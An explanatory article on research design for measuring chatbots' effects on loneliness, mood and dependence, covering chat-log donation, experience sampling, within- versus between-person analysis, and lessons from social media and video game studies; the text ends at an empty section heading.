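# Combining chat logs with momentary self-reports to measure how chatbots affect loneliness, mood and dependence

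## The question and the two kinds of data

A chatbot is a computer program that answers written or spoken messages in everyday language. People use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly for practical tasks, but some also talk to them about their troubles or for company. Services such as Character.AI offer chatbots mainly for these personal conversations. Researchers want to know whether talking to chatbots changes how lonely people feel, what mood they are in and how dependent they become, meaning that they struggle to go without the chatbot or feel distressed when it is unavailable. Two kinds of data can help answer this question. A chat log is a stored record of a person's conversations with a chatbot, with the time of each message. A momentary self-report is a short questionnaire that a person answers during daily life about how they feel now or felt in the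 last few hours. With both kinds of data from the same people over the same weeks, researchers can compare chatbot use and feelings hour by hour.

A single survey cannot do this, however large it is. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 20,847 members of online panels, collected in April and May 2025. Participants reported how often they used AI and completed the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire on symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, scored from 0 to 27. About one in ten used AI every day. Of these daily users, 32.0% scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for at least moderate depression, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, gender, education, income, ethnicity and type of area, daily users had 29% higher odds of reaching the threshold (95% confidence interval 15% to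 46%). The difference in risk, about six people in every hundred before adjustment, is smaller than this figure suggests, because odds compare the people above a threshold with the people below it. People who used AI once a day scored about 1.1 points higher on the PHQ-9 than people who never used it, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.9 points higher, so there is no sign of a steady rise with heavier use.

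### Four explanations of the link

Perlis and colleagues say their results could mean that AI causes harm, that depression affects AI use, or neither. Four explanations are worth separating because each would produce a different pattern in data that follow people over time.

A selection effect is a link between chatbot use and well-being that arises because certain people, or people in certain states, choose to use chatbots more. For example, someone who lives alone and works from home may fill some long, empty evenings with a chatbot, but may have been lonely for years before chatbots existed. If stable differences like this explained the whole link, heavy users would be lonelier than light users on the first day of a study, and the gap would stay about the same even if their use changed. Each person would feel about as lonely in a week of unusually heavy chatting as in any other week.

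Reverse causation is the form of selection in which the outcome drives the use, as when a person opens the chatbot because they feel lonely. Lee (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) use and depressive symptoms*, a commentary on the survey, finds this as plausible as a harmful effect, since a chatbot is always available and requires little of a distressed person. It would fit the survey's finding that personal use went with more depressive symptoms while use for work or school did not. In hour-by-hour data, loneliness at four o'clock would predict messages at five, but those messages would not improve a prediction of loneliness at six that already included the four o'clock rating. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a similar pattern over a longer period in a study of Chinese adolescents, where anxiety and depression predicted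 later dependence on AI but dependence did not predict worse mental health.

A third possibility is a shared cause, or confounder, which affects both chatbot use and the outcome and so creates a link between them. A break-up, for example, can lower a person's mood and also give them a lot to ask a chatbot about. Use and low mood then rise together although neither causes the other. The link should shrink when researchers compare only weeks that are alike in this respect, but to do that they need to have measured the confounder. Adjusting for social media use did not change Perlis and colleagues' result, but they had no record of earlier psychiatric diagnoses. David Ellis, a behavioural scientist at the University of Bath, named social isolation as another possible confounder in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on the association between Generative AI use*, a collection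 of comments on the survey.

Finally, chatbot use may have a real effect, leaving a person more or less lonely after a conversation than they would have been without it. If researchers decided at random who used a chatbot, the two groups would then come to differ in loneliness, whereas under the other three explanations they would not. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a trial of this kind in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*.

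The four can operate together and cancel each other out. If lonely people seek out chatbots and the chatbots comfort them, selection makes users look lonelier than non-users while the comfort makes them look less lonely. Even the direction of a cross-sectional link, one measured at a single point in time, is therefore hard to interpret. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older adults in Guangzhou who used conversational AI for companionship were less lonely than others. This could equally be because the AI comforted them or because sociable people were readier to try it. Following people for longer helps but may not settle the question. The twelve-month panel in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* gave some evidence for each direction, depending on the measure of loneliness.

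The link could also come from the way people fill in questionnaires. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, objected in the Science Media Centre collection that people with depression tend to overestimate their use of technology. They would then appear to use it more than non-depressed people with identical habits. Using recorded use instead of self-reports removes this particular error.

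### What a chat log contains

Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected donated logs from 300 ChatGPT users for *Bowling with ChatGPT*. Donated logs are chat logs that users export and consent to give to researchers. Each log contained the user's messages, the replies, an identifier for every conversation and message, the time of creation, the model and the type of content. Together the logs contained about 825,000 exchanges between December 2022 and January 2026. Researchers can use them to see when a person used the chatbot, how much they wrote and what they wrote about. The logs also cover the time before the person had heard of the study, when they had no reason to behave differently because of it.

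Length of use has to be inferred, because chat logs record when each message was sent but not when the user stopped reading. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study of 36 US undergraduates, sessions averaged 13.2 minutes. In the logs that Karnam and colleagues collected, conversations averaged 16.6 hours, presumably because people return to old conversations and the count includes the time in between.

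Chat logs are a less reliable guide to how a person felt, because words about feelings can mislead. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), a study by Claude's maker, Anthropic, analysed 131,484 personal or emotional conversations and found that users' language typically became slightly more positive between the beginning and the end. Anthropic cautioned that this finding was about expressed language, "not emotional states", and suggested that people may start by presenting a problem in negative words and then discuss it more neutrally. That could produce the same shift in language whether or not anyone felt better.

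A log also doesn't show who else was in the room, or whether the user had just been on the phone with a friend. Most seriously for this question, it contains nothing about the evenings when the user stayed away from the chatbot. Without some measure of how the user felt on those evenings, researchers can't compare them with the evenings when the user did chat.

Adding one questionnaire closes only part of the gap. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, paired survey answers with automated analysis of conversations because answers may reflect how people see themselves more than what they do. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI, had survey answers from 1,131 users and chat histories from 237 of them. Those histories contained 464,687 messages, or nearly 2,000 per donor, but a single survey provides only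 one measurement of each donor's well-being to compare with them.

### What momentary self-reports add

The repeated readings come from momentary self-reports, a method psychologists call experience sampling or ecological momentary assessment (EMA). *Ecological momentary assessment* (2008) describes it as repeated sampling of people's current behaviour and experience in their natural surroundings. A phone app prompts people to answer the questionnaire several times a day, whether or not they have used a chatbot.

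Asking people at the end of a month how lonely they had been would produce poor answers, for reasons Schwarz (2007) explains in *Retrospective and Concurrent Self-Reports*. People remember the intensity of a feeling poorly, so they reconstruct it, relying heavily on its worst and last moments. In one study, patients rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. A patient whose procedure lasted more than twice as long as another's, with a similar peak, remembered less pain because the end was milder. People also use their present state to judge the past. When patients with chronic pain recalled the previous week, those in more pain at the time of asking overestimated their earlier pain, compared with their own diaries. Someone who answers a two-week questionnaire such as the PHQ-9 on a bad evening may likewise overestimate their earlier symptoms. People are little better at reporting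 frequent, unremarkable behaviour, because they estimate it from a rough daily rate instead of counting occasions. This is another reason to measure chatbot use from logs.

Asking people about the present relies much less on memory, but it doesn't remove the other weaknesses of self-report, such as misread questions and the influence of question order and answer options. Recall is also worth measuring, because people act on what they remember. Whether someone returns to a chatbot tomorrow may depend more on how they remember yesterday's conversation than on how they felt during it.

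### Differences between people and changes within one person

Repeated readings let researchers separate between-person differences from within-person changes, which a single survey cannot do. A between-person difference is the gap between one person's usual level and another's, while a within-person change is a shift in the same person's level over time. The two can show opposite patterns. For example, a heart attack is more likely during exercise than at rest, yet people who exercise more have fewer heart attacks.

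Ana and Ben are two invented chatbot users. Ana averages 10 minutes a day with a chatbot and rates her loneliness at 20 on a scale from 0 to 100. Ben averages 60 minutes and rates his at 50. He spends 50 more minutes a day than Ana and rates his loneliness 30 points higher, a difference of 6 points for every 10 minutes. Each of them has light days, 10 minutes below their own average, and an equal number of heavy days, 10 minutes above it.

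| | Light day | Heavy day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 min, loneliness 22 | 20 min, loneliness 18 | 10 min, loneliness 20 |
| Ben | 50 min, loneliness 52 | 70 min, loneliness 48 | 60 min, loneliness 50 |

Within each person, ten more minutes go with 2 fewer points. Fitting one straight line to all the days, ignoring whose they were, would give a rise of 4.9 points per ten minutes. That figure describes neither Ana nor Ben, because it blends the within-person and between-person slopes. It is weighted towards the between-person slope because Ana and Ben differ from each other far more than either varies from day to day.

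Real data can also show different patterns within a person and between people. In *Association Between the Severity of Depressive Symptoms and Human-Smartphone Interactions*, people reported more loss of interest at times when they used fewer different phone apps than usual for them, but those who habitually used fewer apps than others did not tend to report more loss of interest.

The main advantage of the within-person figure is that Ana's childhood, personality and income are the same on her light days as on her heavy days, so they cannot explain why those days differ. As Rohrer and Murayama (2023) explain in *These are not the effects you are looking for*, stable characteristics drop out of the comparison only if their influence also stays constant during the study. Anything that changes from day to day can still distort it. Suppose Ana and Ben use the chatbot mostly for work, so their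 heavy days are spent in the office with colleagues and their light days at home. If the extra company on office days lowers loneliness by 3 points for every ten minutes of extra use, and the chatbot itself raises it by 1 point, the data will show the same fall of 2 points. Reverse causation is also still possible, since a person may chat less on evenings when they are too low to do anything.

Looking at the next day's loneliness instead does not automatically help. In Rohrer and Murayama's example, a party makes people talkative at once and happy for several days, so talkativeness appears to cause the later happiness. In *Experiments in Daily Life*, Neubauer, Koval and colleagues (2025) also say that observation in daily life does not support strong causal conclusions. They add that even a real within-person effect need not turn into a lasting difference between people.

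### Stating the causal question

For one person on one occasion, a causal effect is the difference between two outcomes, only one of which will ever happen:

effect = *Y*(1) − *Y*(0)

*Y*(1) is Ben's loneliness at nine this evening if he spends part of the evening with the chatbot, and *Y*(0) is his loneliness at nine if he does not. Nobody can observe both, so researchers estimate averages over many people or occasions. They must also choose what 1 and 0 stand for. As Rohrer and Murayama argue about talkativeness and happiness, one could mean many different effects, and no single one deserves to be called *the* effect. Researchers asking a question about chatbots must settle four things.

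The first step is to specify the outcome, because loneliness, mood and dependence can change in different directions. A conversation might make someone feel less lonely for an hour but also make the next evening without the chatbot harder to bear.

The kind of use may also matter. Lee distinguishes using AI to solve practical problems, consulting it as an adviser and returning to it as a companion, and expects companion-like use to show stronger links with loneliness. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no link between depressive symptoms and how often students used generative AI overall. Searching for information was associated with slightly fewer symptoms, and chat or companionship with slightly more. Total minutes would mostly measure practical use, because only 2.9% of the Claude conversations that Anthropic sampled were personal or emotional.

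The comparison is the part that studies most often leave vague. "Without the chatbot" may mean no use, somewhat less use, or the same minutes spent on another activity, such as calling a friend or watching television. Zhao and colleagues describe two routes by which even practical use could matter. AI may save time that people then spend with others, or it may replace the colleague they would have asked. An analysis that holds time with other people constant would exclude both routes, and with them much of the effect.

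Whether a chatbot seems to reduce or increase loneliness can depend on the time span measured. A conversation may relieve loneliness within the hour, but the user may still be lonelier over the month if such conversations gradually replace phone calls to friends. Twenty-eight days of data provide little evidence about a change that takes a year.

An invented study illustrates these choices. For 28 days, it follows 300 adults who already use a chatbot. They donate their chat logs for the period and receive five prompts a day to rate their loneliness from 0 to 100. The main question is how much the rating at one prompt would change if the person had spent ten more minutes since the previous prompt in personal conversation with the chatbot, instead of whatever they would otherwise have been doing. The second question is whether using the chatbot less over the whole four weeks would leave people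 less lonely or less dependent at the end.

The schedule is realistic. Participants in *Identifying daily-living features related to loneliness* answered the question "How lonely do you feel right now?" five times a day, and those in *Objective risk and protective factors for momentary and daily loneliness* rated their loneliness from 0 to 100 at eight random times a day for a week while an app recorded their phone use. In the example study, each person receives 140 prompts, or 42,000 in all if everyone stays to the end. That is a lot of data for comparisons within a person, but the study still has only 300 cases for comparing people's usual levels.

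## Lessons from research on phones, social media and games

Researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether phones, social media and games make people unhappy. Psychologists such as Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt hold that heavy social media use harms many teenagers, especially girls. Others, including Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, hold that the links are small and that nobody has shown them to be causal. Przybylski's group at Oxford now worries that research on AI will run into the same problems. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, blame much of the confusion on poor measures of use, vague causal questions and unsuitable analyses. Chatbot researchers can avoid many of these errors because the older dispute exposed them.

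### Reported use and logged use

For a long time, researchers measured media use by asking people to estimate it. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) gathered the studies that had both an estimate and a log of the same people's use. Across 66 comparisons with about 52,000 participants, the correlation between the two was 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.42). People's estimates therefore account for only about 14% (0.38 squared) of the variation in their logged use. Sample averages were also inaccurate. The mean estimate fell within 5% of the logged mean in only three of 49 comparisons, and it was too high as often as it was too low.

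Errors in reported use that are unrelated to how people feel weaken any real correlation. If logged chatbot use correlates with loneliness at 0.20 and with reported use at 0.38, reported use and loneliness would correlate at only about 0.20 × 0.38, or 0.08, which a small study would probably miss. Errors that depend on how people feel, such as the overestimates that Christopher Ferguson suspects in depressed people, are worse because they can produce a correlation where none exists. Parry and colleagues could not establish from the pooled data which kind of error is more common. They point to several studies in which accuracy depended on how much people used the technology, and to one in which it depended on their well-being.

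*Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* (2025) compared 495 adolescents' phone use, as recorded by an app, with their own estimates of their use over the past year. The estimates were associated with internalizing symptoms, such as anxiety and low mood, but the recorded use was not. The association was tiny (a standardised coefficient of 0.05), so this is weak evidence that the two measures really differ. The gap was wider for scores on a social media addiction questionnaire, where the coefficient was 0.15 for reported use and 0.06 for recorded use. Teenagers who think they are hooked may give high estimates of their hours because of that belief.

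In the meta-analysis, scores on questionnaires about "problematic" media use had a correlation of only 0.25 with logged use, so a high score does not show that someone uses a technology a lot. A chatbot study should measure the amount of use from the log and treat dependence as a separate outcome. Asking participants to estimate their use is still worthwhile, because researchers can then check whether lonelier people overestimate it.

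Logs have errors of their own. Phone trackers sometimes count an app running in the background as active use. Chatbot logs are less prone to this error because the user has to send a message, but they miss conversations on a second account or with another company's chatbot.

### Six hundred million ways to analyse one survey

A large survey may contain dozens of questions about well-being and several about technology. Researchers must choose which questions to combine and which variables to adjust for, often after seeing the data. With tens of thousands of respondents, even a trivial correlation is statistically significant by the usual test. Two teams can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same survey without either making an arithmetic error.

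Orben and Przybylski addressed this in a 2019 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* that became the main reference for the sceptical side. *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of Orben's doctoral thesis, describes the same analysis in more detail. The analysis covered 355,358 adolescents in two American surveys and one British one, and used a method called specification curve analysis. A specification is one complete set of choices about the outcome, the measure of technology use and the control variables. The researcher runs every specification that someone could reasonably defend and plots the results in order of size. Marks below each result show which choices produced it.

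The list can grow very long. The British survey had 24 questions on well-being for teenagers and 25 for their parents, and the analysis allowed the average of any combination of questions from the same respondent. With six measures of technology use, and control variables either in or out, this gives

(2²⁴ − 1 + 2²⁵ − 1) × 6 × 2 = 603,979,752 specifications.

Orben ran 20,004 of the possible analyses. To test whether chance could explain the results, she subtracted the estimated association from each person's well-being score, which created data with no link. She then drew 500 random samples from these data and repeated the whole set of analyses on each. None of the samples produced a median association as large as the one in the original data.

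The link was therefore unlikely to be a fluke, but it was very small. The median standardised coefficient was −0.035 in one American survey, −0.005 in the other and −0.032 in the British one. A coefficient of −0.035 means that a teenager whose technology use is one standard deviation above average has well-being 0.035 standard deviations below average. In the first American survey, eating potatoes had a link with well-being almost as negative as that of technology use, and being bullied had one more than four times as large. In the British data, the answer depended heavily on the choices:

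| Analyses of the British survey | Median coefficient |
|---|---|
| All | −0.032 |
| Parents rated the teenager's well-being | about 0 |
| Teenagers rated their own well-being | −0.046 |
| Hours of social media only | −0.056 |
| Without control variables | −0.068 |
| With control variables | −0.005 |

Twenge and Haidt's side objected to the choice of measures that were pooled. In *But aren't the links between social media use and depression small*, Twenge complains that "screen time" included watching television and merely owning a computer, and that this hid the results for social media. Twenge also argues that parents often don't know how much their children are suffering, and that parents' ratings made up 73% of the British data, or eight of eleven scales. That figure holds for the established questionnaires, but the curve that Orben describes also contained single questions and random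 combinations, and parents supplied 834 of its 1,667 well-being measures, or half. Even so, the parents' measures showed almost no link and pulled the median towards zero.

Twenge, Haidt and others then ran their own specification curves on the same surveys. They reproduced the original results when they made the same analytic choices. When they looked at social media separately, analysed girls and boys separately, gave each scale equal weight and dropped some control variables, the median coefficients linking girls' social media use to mental health lay between −0.11 and −0.24. These links were stronger than those between mental health and binge drinking or hard drug use.

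The choice of control variables is the hardest part of this exchange to settle. Orben's controls included how close teenagers felt to their parents. If social media use damages that closeness, and the loss of closeness makes teenagers unhappy, then adjusting for it removes part of the effect researchers want to measure. But if unhappy homes drive teenagers to social media, not adjusting for closeness makes social media look more harmful than it is. Both could be true, and a survey taken at one time cannot separate them. A specification curve doesn't solve this either, because the median of thousands of wrong models can still be wrong. *Social media and youth mental health* (2024), a paper from the sceptical side, uses simulations to show that curves built from models that leave out confounders lead to biased conclusions.

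Researchers have even more choices when they analyze chatbot data. In the example study, they could measure use by messages, minutes, words or personal conversations only. They could take the loneliness rating from the next prompt, the last prompt of the day or the daily average. They could also adjust for the previous rating or not, and for time with other people or not. These choices alone allow 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 analyses. The researchers should write down one main analysis before they see the data, with a causal reason for each control variable, and publish the results of the other 47 alongside it. They should also separate personal conversations from requests for help with spreadsheets, because combining them would repeat the mistake of counting television as social media.

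### What repeated surveys changed

Video game researchers have avoided relying on self-reported playtime by using game companies' records. In *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being*, Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski (2021) surveyed players of *Plants vs. Zombies: Battle for Neighborville* and *Animal Crossing: New Horizons* and matched their answers to play records from Electronic Arts and Nintendo of America. People who had played more reported slightly better well-being. In *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*, Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022) followed 38,935 players for six weeks, combining records from seven publishers with three surveys of the players. They found little or no evidence that play affected well-being.

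The most likely reason the results differ is that the studies made different comparisons. The first study compared players with one another. Happier people may have more free time, and people who stop enjoying a game tend to stop playing it, which leaves the contented ones among the heavy players. The second study surveyed players three times, so it could also check whether those who had played more than usual later felt better than usual. It also covered more games, which could explain some of the difference. A study that combines donated chat logs with a single questionnaire would have the same weakness as the first study, because accurate logs remove errors in reported use but don't correct for differences in who becomes a heavy user.

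Surveys two weeks apart could miss an effect that fades within the evening. In *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being*, Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues (2025) compared playing time with well-being over periods from one hour to one year, using records of 703 American adults playing 150 Nintendo Switch games. They found no relation and judged that meaningful effects lasting more than two hours after play were unlikely. They also ran equivalence tests, in which researchers name the smallest effect they would care about and check whether the data exclude anything larger. These tests were inconclusive, so the study did not establish that there was no effect. A chatbot study that finds no effect should run equivalence tests too, and its self-report prompts should come soon enough after conversations to detect an effect that lasts an hour or two.

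*An intensive longitudinal dataset of in-game player behaviour and well-being* (Vuorre, Magnusson and colleagues, 2023) describes a research version of *PowerWash Simulator*, a cleaning game, that asked 11,080 players about their well-being while it recorded their play. This is among the closest precedents for joining chat logs to momentary self-reports. Asking people how they feel during an activity may solve the timing problem, but questions that appear only inside a game provide no ratings from evenings when players did something else. A chatbot company that put a mood question in its chat window would have the same gap in its data. Prompts should therefore come from a separate app, at times that do not depend on use.

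The closest study on loneliness itself is *Lonely individuals show distinct patterns of social media engagement* (Wang, Aledavood and Kulshrestha, 2025). The researchers recorded the online activity of a German panel for six months, with 589 people in the phone analysis and 851 in the desktop analysis. They measured loneliness each month with three questions that give a score from 3 to 9. Each additional daily hour of social media was associated with a score 0.085 points higher on phones and 0.102 points higher on desktop computers, which is roughly a twentieth of the spread between people. The model also adjusted for total time online, so these figures compare an hour of social media with another hour online, rather than with an hour offline, such as time with friends.

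Although this study took monthly measurements, it does not separate selection from effect. Its statistical model gave each participant their own baseline level of loneliness but entered social media time as a single term. The coefficient for that term therefore mixes differences between people with changes within each person, like the single line through Ana's and Ben's days. Wang and colleagues suggest that social media may displace time with other people. This explanation would be more convincing if the model estimated the within-person change separately, using one term for a person's average use and another for each month's departure from that average.

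Rodman, Burns and colleagues (2024) made this separation in *Within-Person Fluctuations in Objective Smartphone Use and Emotional Processes During Adolescence*. They followed 26 adolescents in the Boston area for up to a year, recording phone use from screenshots or a tracking app and measuring mood every month. They tested both whether mood predicted phone use and whether phone use predicted mood. After months of better mood than usual, the adolescents spent more time on communication apps and opened social media less often when they picked up their phones. When they opened entertainment apps more than usual, their mood was better than usual. The study found little evidence that using screens or social media more than usual worsened anyone's mood.

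A study of 26 participants is a weak basis for ruling out harm. Its positive findings are also weak, because only nine of the 90 estimates in the main results had intervals that excluded zero, and four or five would be expected to by chance alone. The timing is unclear too. The mood questionnaire asked about the same month in which the phone use took place, so a bad first week could have changed both the use and the rating. Momentary self-reports narrow this overlap from weeks to hours. As Rodman and colleagues acknowledge, the entertainment result may simply reflect free time, since a teenager on holiday watches more videos and is in a better mood. Chatbot use will also rise and fall with free time and deadlines, so a study should record both.

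Evidence that social media use precedes poor mental health would not settle whether one causes the other. In a debate with the psychologist Candice Odgers about teenage depression, Haidt defended the claim that earlier social media use predicts later poor mental health, which After Babel's *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression* calls forward predictability. A harmful effect would produce that pattern, but so would a bad year at school that first keeps a teenager online and later makes them depressed. Mansfield and colleagues note that the links in observational studies shrink when researchers account for how people felt at the start.

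### What happened when people gave it up

Random assignment separates the effects of use from the effects of whatever leads people to use a platform. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to stay off Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Among those who would accept less than $102, the researchers paid a random group $102 to deactivate their accounts. Deactivation freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent with friends and family and some watching television alone. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with the control group, so the average person in the deactivation group was happier than about 54% of the control group. The correlation between Facebook use and well-being among the same people would have suggested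 a much larger effect, as one would expect if much of that correlation came from selection.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2026) reports a much larger pair of trials, run before the 2020 US election. Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues paid nearly 20,000 Facebook users and more than 15,000 Instagram users to deactivate their accounts. The treatment groups stayed off for six weeks, and the control groups for only the first week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. These averages may hide larger effects on some people.

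Other trials have been smaller and less consistent. Ferguson's 2024 meta-analysis of 27 experiments, *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health*, found an average effect of 0.088 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero. Ferguson concluded that the experiments did not support claims of harm. Haidt and Zach Rausch replied that the analysis mixed breaks of a day or less with breaks of several weeks. Someone who gives up a habit may feel worse at first and better later, so averaging short and long breaks together could hide a benefit. They found an improvement when they analyzed only the longer experiments.

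Ferguson's average is almost identical to the effect that Allcott and colleagues found in 2018. The two sides disagree mainly about how certain the figure is and whether an effect so small matters. Large trials can reduce the uncertainty more than another pooling of small ones. But even in a large trial, people know whether they have given up Facebook, and many have read that it is bad for them, so some may report feeling better because they expect to.

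Momentary self-reports can test Haidt and Rausch's objection. A survey at the end of a four-week trial shows only how people felt at the end. Five prompts a day would show whether they felt worse in the first few days without the chatbot and when, if ever, they began to feel better. Data from those first days would also be useful for studying dependence. Zhao and colleagues have already used the deactivation design to study AI.

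Logs are also useful in trials, since participants do not always follow instructions. In *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier*, an experiment on restricting smartphone use, research assistants helped participants take screenshots of their recorded screen time before and after the restriction. In a chatbot trial, researchers can use chat logs to check compliance message by message, provided participants have not moved to another service.

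The choice of participants also limits these trials. Allcott and colleagues could only assign people who were willing to leave Facebook for $102 or less, which may have excluded the users to whom it matters most. A chatbot trial that asks for volunteers will probably miss the people who depend on the chatbot most.

### How large an effect has to be

Better data have settled some of the dispute. Logs showed that people are bad at reporting their own use, and the trials showed that adults who stop using Facebook for a few weeks report feeling slightly better on average. More data of the same kind will not settle how large an effect must be to matter, because the two camps describe the same numbers differently.

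Orben wrote that technology use explains at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being, probably too little to justify a change of policy. Twenge replied that correlations of 0.10 or 0.20 can mean that twice as many heavy users as light users are depressed, and that the correlation between childhood lead exposure and adult IQ is only −0.11. A rough calculation shows how both descriptions can be accurate, assuming that 15% of teenagers are depressed and that use and depression scores both follow a bell curve.

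| Correlation between use and depression | Variation explained | Depressed among light users | Depressed among heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 0.1% | 14% | 16% |
| 0.20 | 4% | 10% | 20% |

Light users here are one standard deviation below average use, and heavy users are one standard deviation above it. The first row matches Orben's median and the second is the top of Twenge's range. In the second row, use explains 4% of the variation in depression, and depression is twice as common among heavy users as among light users. Which row is right is a factual question, and the answer depends on the questions about measures and girls that came up in the specification curve analyses. Whether a doubling counts as large is a matter of judgement. Neither row shows that use caused the depression.

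A single correlation can also hide the shape of a relationship. In *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020) criticized another paper by Orben and Przybylski for relying on linear correlations. If harm begins only at several hours of use a day, a straight line fitted to everyone's data will understate it. The heaviest users are rare in chatbot research, so a study may need to recruit them deliberately to detect such a threshold.

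Haidt argues in his newsletter, After Babel, that social media changed life for a whole generation, including those who don't use it. A girl who quits Instagram on her own may be worse off because her friends are still there, even if all of them would be better off quitting together. Correlations between individuals would then underestimate the harm, as would trials in which individuals quit one by one. This argument is plausible but hard to test, and none of these studies can test it. Mansfield and colleagues reply that much else changed over the same years, so a rise in depression after the arrival of smartphones is weak evidence about the cause. Chatbots could have a similar effect on people who don't use them, which a study of 300 unconnected users would not detect. If people take their troubles to a chatbot instead of phoning a friend, the friend gets fewer calls, whether or not the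 friend has ever used one.

As of 2026 the camps still disagree. *Adolescent life satisfaction and social media use* (Twenge, Diomino and Rio, 2026) extends the case about girls and boys to an international school survey, which again measures use and well-being at only one time. Governments have acted despite the disagreement. In 2024 Australia passed a law to ban social media accounts for under-sixteens, a step that Mansfield and colleagues think the evidence does not support.

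Researchers planning a chatbot study can decide how large an effect would be important before they see the results. Suppose that people's usual loneliness ratings in the example study have a standard deviation of 25 points on the scale from 0 to 100. An effect as large as the one in the first Facebook trial would then move the average rating by about two points, and an effect as large as the Instagram one would move it by one point.

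## Collecting chat logs, and who agrees to share them

Researchers can get chat logs from the users themselves, from software on the users' devices or from the company that runs the chatbot. These routes capture different conversations and reach different people. If certain kinds of people refuse to take part, the results may not apply to them. If participants leave out some of their conversations, the results may be wrong even for the participants, because an evening with a missing conversation looks like an evening without the chatbot.

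### Exports by the user

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, people can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. Karnam and colleagues used this right to collect their 300 donated logs, a dataset they call InVivoGPT. They recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and accepted users with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Participants requested their data from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and uploaded their conversations to the researchers' website. They received $5 for this and another $2 for a short survey. The researchers did not collect the file with names, phone numbers and email addresses.

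An export can go back years, and these participants had been active for 714 days on average. The method also works outside Europe because ChatGPT has a built-in export feature. Half of the InVivoGPT participants lived in the United States. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) used complete exports from paid online workers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

InVivoGPT's entry rules excluded new and occasional users, and its sample was 61% male and mostly under 35. This matters little for describing habitual use but would matter more for studying how dependence begins, since people who have had 100 conversations may already have formed their habits.

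### Software on the browser or phone

Researchers can also write a tool that copies conversations from the chatbot's website. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did this for Character.AI in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026; an earlier version was called *The Rise of AI Companions*). Participants installed a Chrome extension, downloaded their conversations, removed anything they wanted to keep private and uploaded the rest. They also chose which conversations to share, so the logs are incomplete. The researchers suspect that the installation put off people with less technical skill.

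Keyboard software can record what people type into many different chatbots. Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026), in *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, used data from Aura, an app that parents buy to monitor their children's phones and tablets. Its optional keyboard records what the child types and in which app. Between January and September 2025, the keyboard captured messages from 3,363 young people to 88 chatbot apps. The researchers grouped the messages into 42,355 "user-app-days", each containing everything one child typed into one app on one day. In 62%, the child used the chatbot as a tool, such as for homework. Sexual role-play appeared in 15%, and requests for support with sadness, anxiety or loneliness in 3%.

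The keyboard does not record the chatbot's replies, spoken conversations, use through a web browser or chatbots built into apps such as Snapchat. Children could also switch it off, and may have done so before the conversations they most wanted to hide. The researchers therefore could not tell whether a day without data meant that the child had not used a chatbot or that the keyboard was off. This is a serious weakness for a study of loneliness, because such a study depends on comparing times with and without the chatbot.

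Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, measured time spent on chatbots among 6,488 users of Aura, a paid monitoring app, by combining keyboard data with internet traffic to ChatGPT. About a third had used a chatbot app. These users averaged 2.4 minutes a day, but the median was 11 seconds, because a small group accounted for much of the time. The data come only from families who chose to pay for Aura and use its keyboard. This is still a form of self-selection, although the researchers say their approach removes it because nobody had to volunteer for a study.

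### Companies and research chatbots

A chatbot company can analyse conversations without asking anyone to export or install anything. Anthropic did this with emotional conversations with Claude, and Phang, Lampe and colleagues did it with ChatGPT conversations. A company can include people who would never send their logs to a university, but it has logs only from its own chatbot, and outsiders can rarely check its analysis. Karnam and colleagues add that company studies mostly describe whole populations, which hides how one person's use changes over time. To add momentary self-reports, a company would have to ask users to answer them, so it too would be studying volunteers.

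Researchers can run their own chatbot instead of relying on a company's records. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), participants agreed to use a study chatbot for about two weeks and could have individual messages deleted. This method gives researchers a nearly complete log of the study chatbot, but participants may save their personal conversations for the chatbot they normally use.

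WildChat, a public collection of conversations, has a similar weakness. It comes from a third-party service whose users knew their conversations would be shared. Karnam and colleagues compared 300 of its most active users with their own 300 donors. The WildChat users averaged 2.6 exchanges per conversation, and the donors averaged 6.0. The WildChat users may have been more reserved because they knew others would read their messages. They may also have used the service mainly for quick questions, so the comparison does not show how much being observed changes behaviour.

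### Conversations missing from the log

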